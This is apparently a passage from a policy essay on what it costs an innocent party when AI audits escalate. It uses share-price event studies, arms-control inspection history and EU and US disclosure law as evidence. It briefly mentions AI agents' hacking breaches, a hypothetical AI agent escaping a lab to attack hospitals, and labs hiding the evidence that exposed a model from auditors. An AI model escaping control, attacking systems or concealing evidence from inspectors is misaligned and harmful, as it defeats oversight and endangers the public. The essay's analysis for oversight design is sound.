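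Even then, ordinary swings in the share price could hide a sizable effect. The table compares 4 December with two earlier days covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) and *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

| Day | Anthropic | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Anthropic minus Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November | +10.98% | +1.61% | +2.31% | +8.7 points |
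| 30 November | +15.86% | +0.64% | +1.45% | +14.4 points |
| 4 December | +4.1% | −1.47% | −2.37% | +6.5 points |

These were unusually good days, but the shares made other large moves too. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that they rose as much as 39% on the first day of trading and closed 17% higher. They opened 9.5% lower the next morning, according to *Anthropic stock plunges at the opening bell on Wall Street* (The Brussels Times, 2026). On 2 December, they gained 5.7% in the first 50 minutes of trading, and the only related news listed in *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) was a law firm's notice about Nvidia.

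Anthropic had traded on only ten days before 4 December, too few to estimate reliably how its shares move with the market. Suppose their abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 6% on ordinary days. News of the proceedings would then have to cause a fall of about 12% to stand out from ordinary variation. With 36 similar events at different companies, the standard error of the average would drop to 1%, and a researcher could detect an average fall of 2%.

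There were signs of trouble before the report. The breaches happened in the summer, and the Commission sent its information requests in October. Investors who paid the issue price of $83 in November could already know about both, so there is no share price from before the suspicion began. At most, the price movement on 4 December reflects the difference investors saw between an information request and likely proceedings.

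OpenAI is no easier to study. Shares in SoftBank, one of its early investors, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in Tokyo on 4 December, but trading there had ended hours before the report about the EU.

Friday's close was still the latest available price on 6 December. It shows that the report did not cause an immediate collapse in Anthropic's shares. The report may have had no effect, or it may have caused a loss of several percent that better news offset.

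### Customers, lenders and insurers

Share prices reflect investors' guesses about what customers and lenders will do, but there is much less direct evidence of what they actually do. Karpoff told the University of Washington that the largest losses arise "because firms that cheat lose customers and face higher financing costs". He was describing proven cheating, and the estimate behind his claim comes from share prices rather than sales records or loan contracts.

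There seem to be no published figures on how customers, lenders or insurers respond when an AI audit escalates. Insurers have at least one reason to respond, because many companies insure their directors against shareholder lawsuits, which Solomon and Soltes found to be more common after disclosure. An insurer that hears of an escalation could raise the premium at the next renewal or exclude claims connected with the inquiry. A lender could charge a higher interest rate or refuse to extend a loan.

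An authority could gather better evidence on customers from developers, who know how much each customer uses a model through its programming interface. If a suspected developer and several similar ones shared their usage totals, a researcher could compare how usage changed at each after the news. This would be an event study of customers instead of investors, and it would need a longer window because a customer with an annual contract may not leave until it ends.

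### A method for a rough estimate

Until such data exist, a designer can estimate the stigma cost of a false alarm from a few inputs. The *exposed value* is the yearly profit from customers who could hear of the escalation and are free to leave. The other inputs are the percentage of that profit lost, how long the loss lasts, and the share of it that the developer recovers on clearance. The duration has two parts, since some customers may stay away after the authority clears the developer. Ignoring interest:

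stigma cost = exposed value × percentage lost × [years until clearance + (1 − share recovered) × years the remaining loss persists]

The inputs below are hypothetical.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed value per year | €100 million | €100 million | €100 million |
| Percentage lost | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| Years until clearance | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Share recovered on clearance | 90% | 60% | 30% |
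| Years the remaining loss persists | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Stigma cost** | **€1.05 million** | **€13 million** | **€90 million** |

The high estimate is about 86 times the low one, because errors in the inputs multiply. This range is too wide for setting exact compensation, but it can help a designer choose between remedies. In the middle case, clearing the developer in three months instead of six saves €2.5 million. Raising the share recovered from 60% to 80% saves €4 million, so making the clearance more convincing would be worth more than speeding it up.

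An average percentage can mislead if the developer depends on a few large customers. If the bank accounts for half of the exposed value, the developer loses either nothing or €50 million a year from it, depending on whether the bank's updated belief passes its threshold. The designer should estimate the loss from each large customer separately and use the average only for the rest.

For a listed developer, the share price gives a second estimate. If the developer is worth €2 billion, the 5% fall calculated earlier would take €100 million off its market value. The SEC studies suggest trying falls from zero to about 12%, a range that includes Gerken and colleagues' figure of 3.93% over three months and, near the top, Solomon and Soltes's 11.7%. Anthropic's first weeks of trading don't narrow this range.

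Adding the two estimates would double-count lost profits, because the fall in the share price already includes the profits that investors expect the developer to lose. The fall also reflects the possibility that the developer is guilty, which is one reason the €100 million is so much larger than the middle estimate in the table. If clearance fully restores the price, shareholders who kept their shares recover the paper loss. But if the developer had needed money in the meantime and sold €200 million of new shares at the depressed price, its existing shareholders would still lose about €9.5 million to the buyers.

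The weakest input is how much of its lost value a company recovers after an authority clears it, since none of these studies measures that. A designer should therefore test the whole range, from no recovery to full recovery.

The method measures the developer's loss, which is larger than the loss to society because when the bank moves to another supplier, that supplier gains much of the profit the developer loses. To estimate what a false alarm costs the economy, an authority should count mainly the cost of switching and any decline in service quality. To predict how hard developers will resist an escalation, it should count the developer's full loss.

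## Estimating the diplomatic harm between states

A state has no share price, so researchers cannot use an event study to measure how much an accusation harms it. They have to rely on individual cases, mostly from arms control. Suspicions that inspectors settle quietly leave few records, so the best-documented cases are the ones that went badly. These cases probably overstate the typical harm, but they help explain how it happens.

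### Two searches that found nothing

In late July 1993, US intelligence agencies concluded that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was carrying ingredients for mustard gas and nerve gas to Iran. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalled in *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018) that his colleagues thought the intelligence was "solid gold".

The United States began privately, with its diplomats asking whether Chinese law allowed such an export. When China said no, the US ambassador named the ship, but only after it had left Chinese ports, because the CIA feared that China would get rid of the evidence. China replied that the chemicals were not on board. Customs officers in Singapore had confirmed from the ship's cargo list that the suspect container was aboard, but could not open it to check its contents because the containers were packed too tightly.

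China was the first to make the dispute public, according to *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (Los Angeles Times, 1993). US officials then staked their credibility on the accusation. "We know these chemicals are bound for Iran's chemical weapons plants," one said in *Chemicals on Chinese Ship Usable for Arms, U.S. Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1993). Secretary of State Warren Christopher also claimed to have "reliable information", according to *US cargo threat* (The Independent).

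The United States had no legal right to board the ship at sea, so its warships and aircraft followed it for weeks. Several Gulf states refused to let it dock, apparently to stay out of the quarrel. China finally agreed to an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam, with American experts present. The suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens. The inspectors searched the rest of the cargo and found no chemicals there either.

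China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. The State Department only called the incident "unfortunate". The delay was partly a direct burden, since even a secret search would have held up the ship. The humiliation was a stigma cost, as were the Gulf ports' refusals, if the public quarrel caused them.

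The Chinese government was also worried about the vote on 23 September to choose the host of the 2000 Olympic Games. Beijing lost to Sydney by 45 votes to 43. With such a narrow margin, a small loss of goodwill could have mattered, but many members of the US Congress already opposed the bid, and no one can tell whether the ship changed any votes.

The accuser lost credibility too. The United States had recently imposed sanctions on China for allegedly selling missile parts to Pakistan, and Chinese officials now argued that the intelligence behind those sanctions could be wrong as well. Tkacik said China kept bringing up the Yinhe to dismiss later US claims. Observers who learn of a false alarm have reason to raise their estimate of the accuser's false-alarm rate, so they should find its next accusation less convincing, even if it is true.

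The suspicion about Kumchang-ri, a North Korean site with a large network of tunnels, became public through a leak. Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998) recorded that the New York Times cited unnamed US officials that day in a story whose headline called the site "an A-bomb plant". Satellite photographs of the digging had first raised the suspicion. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, it grew when analysts determined that the military crew that had built North Korea's main nuclear complex, at Yongbyon, was also working at Kumchang-ri.

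The evidence was weaker than the headline suggested. An official quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August 1998* (1998) said, "We didn't get any positive identification." Even the Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say* noted that national security officials had reached no conclusions.

The leak endangered the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal in which North Korea froze its known nuclear program in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. Some members of Congress threatened to stop paying for the oil, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. But North Korea also fired a missile over Japan in August 1998, so the tunnels were only part of the reason for the threats.

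North Korea initially demanded $300 million to let inspectors in. The United States refused to pay for access, but in March 1999 it agreed to a project to improve North Korea's potato harvest. It also gave 600,000 tons of food that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. The US government insisted that this was humanitarian aid. NTI treats the food as the price of access and values it at about $300 million. But the United States had given 500,000 tons the year before. If only the increase counts as payment, the price was about $50 million at the same value per ton.

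Fourteen Americans visited the site in May 1999, nine months after the leak. They measured and filmed the tunnels, and found mostly bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to the official report in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). The United States concluded that the site held neither a reactor nor a plant for extracting plutonium, although substantial changes could make room for one (FAS, *Kumchangni*). A second visit found the site unchanged, according to the State Department (2000).

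Skeptics could still argue that North Korea might have removed something, because satellite images had shown more vehicles and people at the site before the first visit. A State Department spokesman answered that construction had not reached the stage at which relevant equipment would be expected. The inspection nevertheless helped the White House meet Congress's conditions for the oil money, and within days an American envoy was in Pyongyang discussing better relations.

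Neither China nor North Korea had agreed in advance to let the United States inspect, so the parties had to negotiate access while the suspicion was public. AI inspections risk the same problem until a treaty sets their terms. Paying for access each time could reward a state for looking suspicious. According to Brookings' *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004), US Under Secretary of State Reginald Bartholomew gave a similar warning in 1991 that once the United States began paying states to meet their existing nuclear obligations, there would be no end to it.

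### The same tool in Romania and North Korea

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Most states accept these checks under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). If the information the agency ordinarily receives is not enough for these checks, it may request a *special inspection*, which goes beyond its routine visits and can include other sites.

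Romania itself asked for an IAEA special inspection. In May 1992, its new government reported that scientists under the communist regime had carried out undeclared experiments in 1985 to extract plutonium from used fuel. The IAEA's director general told the agency's 35-member Board of Governors that Romania had broken its obligations. The Board passed no resolution and had the matter reported to the UN Security Council "for information purposes" only, according to UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020). Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's inspections, wrote in Policy Watch's *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* that the affair "did not make headlines".

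The reaction was calm even though Romania had broken the rules. Its new government could blame the old one, and asking for an inspection signaled that it had little left to hide. A developer that reports its own problem and invites an AI auditor in may get some of the same benefit, but less if the managers responsible are still in charge.

In North Korea, laboratory results were the trigger. The government said it had extracted plutonium in a single operation in 1990, but the IAEA's samples suggested several. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared the declared plutonium and the waste to mismatched gloves in a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993).

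Blix first tried to avoid a formal escalation by asking, in late 1992, for an informal visit to two sites that might hold nuclear waste. He thought a visit would be "less dramatic" than a special inspection. North Korea did not agree, and Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. The Board then met in closed session and saw satellite photographs in which earth, trees and shrubs covered an apparent waste site.

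On 25 February, the Board called on North Korea to give access to both sites. According to Brookings, the Board left the words "special inspections" out of its resolution and gave North Korea a month to comply in order to win China's support. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 12 March, 31 days after Blix's formal request. The Board declared North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April. On 11 May, the Security Council voted 13 to 0 to call on North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to the United Nations. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

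The request may not have been the main cause of the withdrawal. The United States and South Korea were holding Team Spirit, a large military exercise that North Korea regarded as a nuclear threat. Japanese officials had warned that North Korea might react especially badly if the exercise coincided with the dispute over inspections. North Korea's withdrawal statement blamed US nuclear threats and the agency's loss of impartiality, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). North Korea may also have wanted to hide plutonium. An authority can at least avoid this kind of bad timing by checking what else is happening before it escalates.

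The soft wording and closed session did not keep North Korea in the treaty, though the wording helped win over China. North Korea objected mainly to the inspection itself. Its official account, *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative* (Pak, 1995), accused the IAEA of joining in a "big power's" espionage and compared opening its military sites to disarming. A state that complies with every limit on AI training could refuse inspectors out of the same fear, because its data centers may hold military plans.

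### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

On 31 May 2025, journalists obtained a confidential IAEA report concluding that Iran had carried out secret nuclear work at three undeclared sites as part of a program that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June, the agency's Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, under which the agency checks Iran's nuclear material. The Board cited Iran's years of inadequate cooperation with the agency's questions. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June.

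Iran's foreign ministry accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of publishing a biased report that gave the attackers a pretext and made the agency a partner in the war. Grossi replied that inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon, and that the use of force was a political decision not based on the report. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in early July.

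The resolution came a day before the attack, but the timing doesn't prove that it caused the attack. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024. President Trump's 60-day deadline for a nuclear deal had also just expired. The resolution could still have influenced the timing of the attack or made it easier to defend in public. To settle the question, a historian would need evidence of what Israel would have done if the vote had failed.

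Other cases make a simple link between a non-compliance finding and a military attack less likely. The Board had found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and no attack followed. A reported Israeli air strike destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007 without any such finding beforehand. Even so, Iran's charge did not have to be correct to cause harm. The agency lost access to sites it had been inspecting, just when other states most wanted to know what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium.

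### What could happen between the United States and China over AI

In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents discussed AI again in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Without a shared text, the two sides may later disagree about whether either has broken the agreement.

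A dialogue and an incident channel let a government ask questions, but they do not by themselves give it a right to inspect. Suppose an AI agent breaks into the computers of several American hospitals, and US intelligence suspects that the agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory. The United States could ask China about the break-in through the channel. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it could demand access to the laboratory's records or accuse China in public, even though the laboratory may have had nothing to do with the break-in.

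Loss of face would be a serious risk because both governments have presented themselves as responsible about AI. Asking privately limits the damage, but only while both sides want to keep the matter private. An innocent government can benefit from presenting itself as a victim of bullying, and China itself publicized the Yinhe dispute. The Kumchang-ri leak came from the accuser's side. A US–China incident channel would be vulnerable both to publicity by the accused and to leaks from the accuser's side.

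*Retaliation in kind* is probably more likely with AI audits than it was in the nuclear cases. None of the accused states in those cases responded by inspecting its accuser, and North Korea could hardly have forced an inspection on the United States. But the United States and China both have leading AI developers and large intelligence services. China could respond to a question about its laboratory by accusing an American company of a similar escape. Under a treaty with mutual inspections, it could also request an inspection in return, and penalties for abusive requests might discourage this only when the abuse is clear.

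*Withdrawal* from an AI dialogue would be easier than withdrawal from the NPT but would destroy less. A state must give three months' notice to leave the NPT, which left time to persuade North Korea to suspend its decision, whereas a government can leave a dialogue by canceling the next meeting. At present, the two countries would lose a means of communication rather than an inspection system. Under a future AI treaty, they would have more to lose. In 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, North Korea stopped all cooperation with the IAEA inspectors who had been monitoring a freeze at other facilities (Carlson 2020, *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*). The accusation about one activity was followed by the loss of information about several. A notice period would not prevent this, but it would give diplomats time to respond.

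*A pretext for others* would probably take a milder form than in Iran. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a military attack over a suspicious AI incident would be extremely dangerous for the attacker. An American or Chinese politician could more safely cite the incident as a reason to relax limits on their own country's AI companies. Other states could also use it to justify faster development, so an accusation against an innocent laboratory could weaken restraint in countries that had no part in the dispute.

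*Exposed intelligence sources* could be a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear weapons. CIA analysts fought the State Department to keep satellite photographs of North Korea secret, according to Brookings. The agency's director eventually released them to strengthen the case. A satellite can keep taking photographs after its pictures become public, but a source inside an AI laboratory may be arrested, and a secret connection to its network may be cut off. If the United States learned about the escaped agent from such a source or connection, it would have to choose between making a weak case and losing its access.

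An escalation can also reveal the inspectors' methods. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, former IAEA staff recalled that North Korea let inspectors take samples without knowing how much the analysis could reveal. North Korea found out when the agency confronted it with the results. A laboratory that learns which log file or test exposed its model could hide the evidence next time.

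A state might even plant a trigger to provoke a false accusation. Tkacik and his colleagues wondered whether China had deliberately fed them false intelligence about the Yinhe, but they never found out. A state could plant signs of a forbidden AI training run, let its rival make the accusation, and then open a compliant data center to the press. The accuser would lose credibility and might reveal how it had obtained the false information.

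Clearing an innocent party would also be harder than it was in Dammam, where inspectors could look inside every container, because they cannot be sure they have seen every copy of an AI model. Some suspicion remained even after inspectors found only rock at Kumchang-ri. If a search of the Chinese laboratory found no trace of the escaped agent, American officials could still wonder whether someone had deleted it, and the stigma cost would last longer as a result.

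### When publicity can help

The opposing view is that a public accusation can enforce compliance. China at first refused to let anyone inspect the Yinhe but gave way after weeks of public pressure. North Korea agreed to open the tunnels after Congress had threatened to withhold the oil money. Iran received an IAEA team in February 2003, after public reports about undeclared nuclear facilities. Publicity lets other states add pressure and makes it harder for the accuser to drop the matter quietly.

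An accusation that leads to an inspection can also help the accused party. Carlson argues that impartial inspection would protect North Korea against unfounded accusations. North Korea was under public suspicion over Kumchang-ri for nine months, but it gained an official American finding in its favor and the prospect of better relations. If the suspicion had stayed within the US government, North Korea might have had no chance to disprove it.

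But publicity may work best for gaining access to sites where there is nothing to find. The Yinhe and Kumchang-ri searches both found nothing, while North Korea refused access in 1993, when the agency's evidence pointed to undeclared plutonium. Iran in 2003 is a counterexample, because inspectors gained access and then found breaches of Iran's obligations. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a designer should not assume that pressure works equally well on guilty and innocent states.

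The choice also depends on how much an accuser could lose. In a hypothetical case, a private request gets access 40% of the time and a public accusation 60%, but publicity raises the chance that the accused state leaves the agreement from 4% to 10%. Publicity then adds 20 percentage points to the chance of access and 6 points to the chance of withdrawal. A public accusation is worth making only if losing the agreement would be less than about 3.3 times as bad as failing to get access this once. If the agreement also covers dozens of other data centers, losing it would probably be much worse than that.

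An accuser can often get some of the benefit of going public just by threatening to do so if a private request fails. The threat gives the other state a reason to cooperate while it can still avoid embarrassment, but much of that reason is gone once the accuser goes public. The private stage also needs a deadline. The IAEA noticed inconsistencies in North Korea's account in July 1992 but did not formally request a special inspection until February 1993. In the meantime, satellite photos showed the suspected waste site being covered with earth and newly planted trees.

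## Deciding who is told that an audit has escalated

An authority that escalates an audit has to decide whom to tell, since a private request stays private only if few people know of it. The hypothetical regulator that wants the twelfth developer's weights could tell only the developer, or it could also inform other regulators, count the case in a yearly total, or publish the developer's name. A wider audience includes more people who need the news to protect themselves, but also more people who could use it against an innocent developer.

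### The fact, the reason and the findings

An authority can keep three things secret: the *fact* that an audit has escalated, the *reason* it escalated, such as a test result or a complaint, and the *findings* of the deeper check. Confidentiality rules usually focus on the findings, which may contain trade secrets, but observers can start to avoid a developer as soon as they learn that its audit has escalated.

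Telling observers why an audit escalated can help some innocent developers. Suppose that 30 of the 67 escalations in the base example follow complaints, and three of those developers are violators. The other 37 follow odd test results, and 15 of those developers are violators. Observers who know only that an audit escalated put the chance of a violation at 26.9% for all 67, so a customer like the bank, which leaves when the chance exceeds 20%, would leave any of them. Observers who also know the reason put the chance at 10% after a complaint and 40.5% after an odd test result. The bank would then stay with the 30 developers that drew complaints, 27 of which are innocent. The 22 innocent developers with odd test results would lose the bank either way, and investors would think even less of them once they knew the reason.

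Publishing the reason for an escalation can expose a whistleblower or show other developers which test to prepare for. If the authority lets developers choose whether to disclose the reason, those that drew only a complaint will say so, and outsiders will infer that the rest escalated for more serious reasons. An authority that wants to keep the reason secret therefore has to stop every developer from revealing it.

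### Five possible audiences

| Who knows | Who gains | Who loses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority alone | The authority, which can repeat its tests by surprise | A developer with an innocent explanation that nobody asks for; users of a dangerous model | The authority needs the developer's help to go deeper |
| The audited party too | The developer, which can explain or fix the problem | Users, and investors who trade with better-informed executives | A guilty party hides evidence, or someone leaks |
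| Other regulators or treaty members | Foreign authorities, which can protect their own users | A developer whose secrets travel further; a state whose rivals are members | More people can leak, and a rival can use the news |
| The public, in delayed totals | Legislators and researchers who want to judge the authority | Few, if the totals are large | Outsiders guess the names behind small totals |
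| The public, by name | Customers who can act, and witnesses who can come forward | Innocent parties | Some observers never hear that the authority cleared the party |

The authority can keep an escalation to itself only in the early part of an AI inquiry. It can put thousands more chemistry questions to the model through the ordinary interface without anyone noticing, but it has to ask the developer for the weights. Waiting too long to tell the developer also wastes time if the developer could have explained the gap in a day by producing the record of a changed filter.

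*Telling the audited party* is roughly how US bank supervision begins. A bank learns its rating but is not allowed to reveal it. Informal measures, such as a memorandum of understanding, also stay confidential. Supervisors must publish final orders, and they must also publish enforceable written agreements unless they find that doing so would harm the public interest. The public therefore hears of many problems only after the supervisor has acted formally. Deposit insurance protects most depositors in the meantime. A company that has built its product on a dangerous AI model has no such insurance, so the same silence could harm it much more.

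The White House accord of September 2026 also keeps an auditor's suspicions largely within the audited company. Six AI companies agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator check whether their safety controls work. An independent committee of the company's board receives the auditor's reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Mascellino mentions no provision for sending those reports to the government or to customers. The companies have promised to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

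If such an auditor sees something odd and asks for deeper access, the company may be the only other party that knows. This avoids stigma but leaves the auditor with no one else to tell if the board ignores the problem. Under US law, if a financial auditor reports a serious illegal act to the board because management has failed to deal with it, the company must notify the SEC within one business day, and the auditor must do so if the company does not. An AI accord could copy this rule, which would keep most suspicions private but still alert an authority when the company won't act.

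Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the concern is reasonable because customers could mistake a favorable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole model.

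*Telling other authorities* increases the number of people who could leak the news. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of leaking, independently of the others. If ten officials know, the chance of a leak is about 5%. If three people in each of the EU's 27 member states also know, it is about 37%. An authority can limit the number of people who know by telling only the countries where customers face a serious risk.

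The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the CWC, is unusually secretive at this level. Its members can consult one another, with the organization's help, about doubts over compliance, but the OPCW publishes almost nothing about how many consultations there are, what they concern or how they end. This spares a wrongly suspected state a public accusation. But if a rumor gets out, the state has no published result to show, and outsiders cannot judge whether the consultations resolve doubts or just hide them. A new AI inspectorate would have a further reason to publish something, because nobody yet knows how often its checks would raise false alarms.

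*Delayed totals* could supply that record. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, but from January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information. SB 53 covers incidents rather than escalations, and a developer that reports an incident has not necessarily broken a rule, but keeping individual reports private and publishing totals would suit escalations too.

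Publishing only the number of escalations can still expose a company, because there are so few leading developers. If the invented regulator announces that one of the twelve faces an escalation, an observer's estimate of the chance of a violation rises from 2% to only 2.4% for each. But the estimate rises to 13.5% for each of the remaining two if the observer can rule out ten developers, and to 26.9% for the last one if they can rule out eleven, the same as if the regulator had named it. The authority should therefore withhold very small totals or combine several years. It should also count a case only after it ends. SEC investigations lasted over three years on average, so a total published a year after cases opened would include many companies still under suspicion.

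*Naming the party* gives customers the most information, but it helps little if nobody can then determine whether the suspicion is correct. In 1997, Cuba accused the United States of a biological attack from the air. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, held a formal consultation that reached no official conclusion. An AI agreement with a public accusation procedure but no technical staff would have the same weakness.

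### What EU law keeps secret

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires everyone who helps apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in that work. The article protects trade secrets, including source code, and the effectiveness of inspections, investigations and audits. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

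These rules plainly cover most findings, but it is less clear that they cover the fact of an escalation, because the Commission creates that information by deciding to open an evaluation rather than obtaining it from someone else. A better legal argument for silence is that publicity could damage the investigation. *Recital 167*, in the Act's preamble, also mentions the integrity of administrative proceedings. But both considerations protect the authority's work rather than the developer's reputation, so they carry less weight when publicity would help the inquiry, for example by bringing in witnesses.

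Article 78 also leaves the authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings. Where necessary, the Commission can share a developer's confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

A 2025 commentary on Oxford Law Blogs argued that Article 78 is unbalanced in practice, although its wording seems to balance business secrets against enforcement. It proposed giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. That would help an authority see more without exposing a developer's secrets, but it would not settle whether customers should know that the authority is examining the developer.

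The European Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, lets the Commission demand a model's weights before starting proceedings. The provider will know about the demand, but if it has had to switch off its logs, it will not know what the evaluators did. It also cannot see the Commission's file until it receives preliminary findings. It then gets the documents those findings mention, with business secrets removed, while a few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file.

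Others may learn of a case while it is under way. Independent experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must protect the information they see. If proceedings began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, the Commission must hear that company's views before closing the case. The complainant, possibly a competitor, may therefore learn before the developer's customers that the Commission plans to close the case.

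Neither Article 78 nor the regulation contains a rule on announcing that an evaluation or proceedings have opened or closed. In EU competition cases, the Commission may make the opening of proceedings public, but it must inform the companies first. An AI developer is not guaranteed such a warning and cannot insist on an announcement when the case ends.

### The EU inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

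OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their AI agents' breaches in the summer of 2026 before they told the public. On 31 July, Commission officials confirmed that they were in contact with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

Even that mild remark gave traders something to interpret. Newsquawk's *European Commission says it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI* said that such contact usually comes before information-gathering, and that any formal process comes later, often after months.

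The AI Office's first formal requests, the general questionnaire of 24 August that Mätzler described, were close to a fixed check. AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* used a stronger label for a further incident in September, though the Commission spokesman it quoted had said only that the Commission had received an incident report and "We're looking into it".

The requests that OpenAI and Anthropic received in October were an escalation, unlike the August questionnaire. According to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin, both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient. Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by Stanciuc, said the Commission wanted more detail about the summer's breaches, including whether they had affected organizations in the EU.

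The Commission did not single out the companies in public. On 9 October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In a speech on 14 October, she mentioned requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, again without naming any companies. A listener could have taken both remarks to refer to the general questionnaire.

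The press named both companies the same day. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) stated that the EU "is investigating" them. The German site Golem seems to have made a stronger claim. The web address of its story, which aimo_admin (2026) posted that day in *#naendlich #eu #openai #antrophic*, contains the German for "EU opens official proceedings", although the Commission had opened none.

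Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings would start that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information, which corrected any impression that proceedings were already open but did not deny the plan. The next day, Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) told Chinese readers, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, that the two companies faced a formal EU investigation, and left out the Commission's reply.

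The case is a poor test of whether secrecy can protect an innocent company, because both companies had already published the incidents that led to the requests. Customers who left might have done so without any EU inquiry. The case is better evidence that an authority that says little loses control of how its inquiry is labelled. In October, the Commission could have confirmed that it had sent both companies targeted requests, and that it had made no finding and opened no proceedings. This would have done little extra harm once Euronews had named them, though in a case nobody had heard of, the same statement would have started the suspicion.

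Formally opening proceedings could also mislead customers about the reason for them. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts question whether it covers incidents during testing. Proceedings could fail because the Act does not apply, even if the company's precautions were poor. They could also lead to a fine after the company had fixed its precautions. An announcement that separated the legal dispute from any current danger to users would be much more useful to customers than the word "investigation".

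### When a listed company must tell investors

The developer may have to disclose the escalation even if the authority would prefer silence. Anthropic was private when it briefed the Commission in July, but its shares were trading in New York by the time Bloomberg reported the planned proceedings. It had taken on new duties to investors during the inquiry.

The SEC requires companies listed in the United States to report only certain events promptly, and an ordinary regulatory inquiry is not one of them. But a company's regular reports must describe important legal proceedings, including those it knows a government is contemplating. The company must also avoid half-truths, so a developer that tells investors that regulators have raised no concerns about its model cannot stay silent about a demand for the weights.

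US courts have generally not treated an investigation as a legal proceeding that a company must disclose, at least before the authority decides to bring a case. Under US rules, a company could therefore often keep a request for information private, unless its silence made another statement misleading. If the company knows that the authority plans to open proceedings, that plan is harder to leave out of its next report. Bloomberg's story does not establish whether Anthropic knew of such a plan, because it relies on unnamed people's account of the Commission's plans rather than a notice from the Commission.

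The duty also depends on how investors would react. US courts weigh an uncertain event's probability against its size. In the base example, news of an escalation should lower the developer's share price by about 5%, a drop that many investors would want to know about. Stigma can therefore create a duty to disclose, and disclosure adds to the stigma. An innocent developer cannot avoid this duty by arguing that the suspicion is false, since investors may care about the expected loss whether or not a violation occurred.

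Companies with shares listed in the EU face a broader duty. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, they must publish, as soon as possible, inside information that directly concerns them. They may delay if publication would harm their legitimate interests, the delay does not contradict what they last said on the matter, and they can keep the information secret. If a rumor is accurate enough to show that the information is no longer secret, they must publish. A leak like the one on 4 December could therefore force a company that had been allowed to delay to publish quickly, with little time to agree on wording with the authority.

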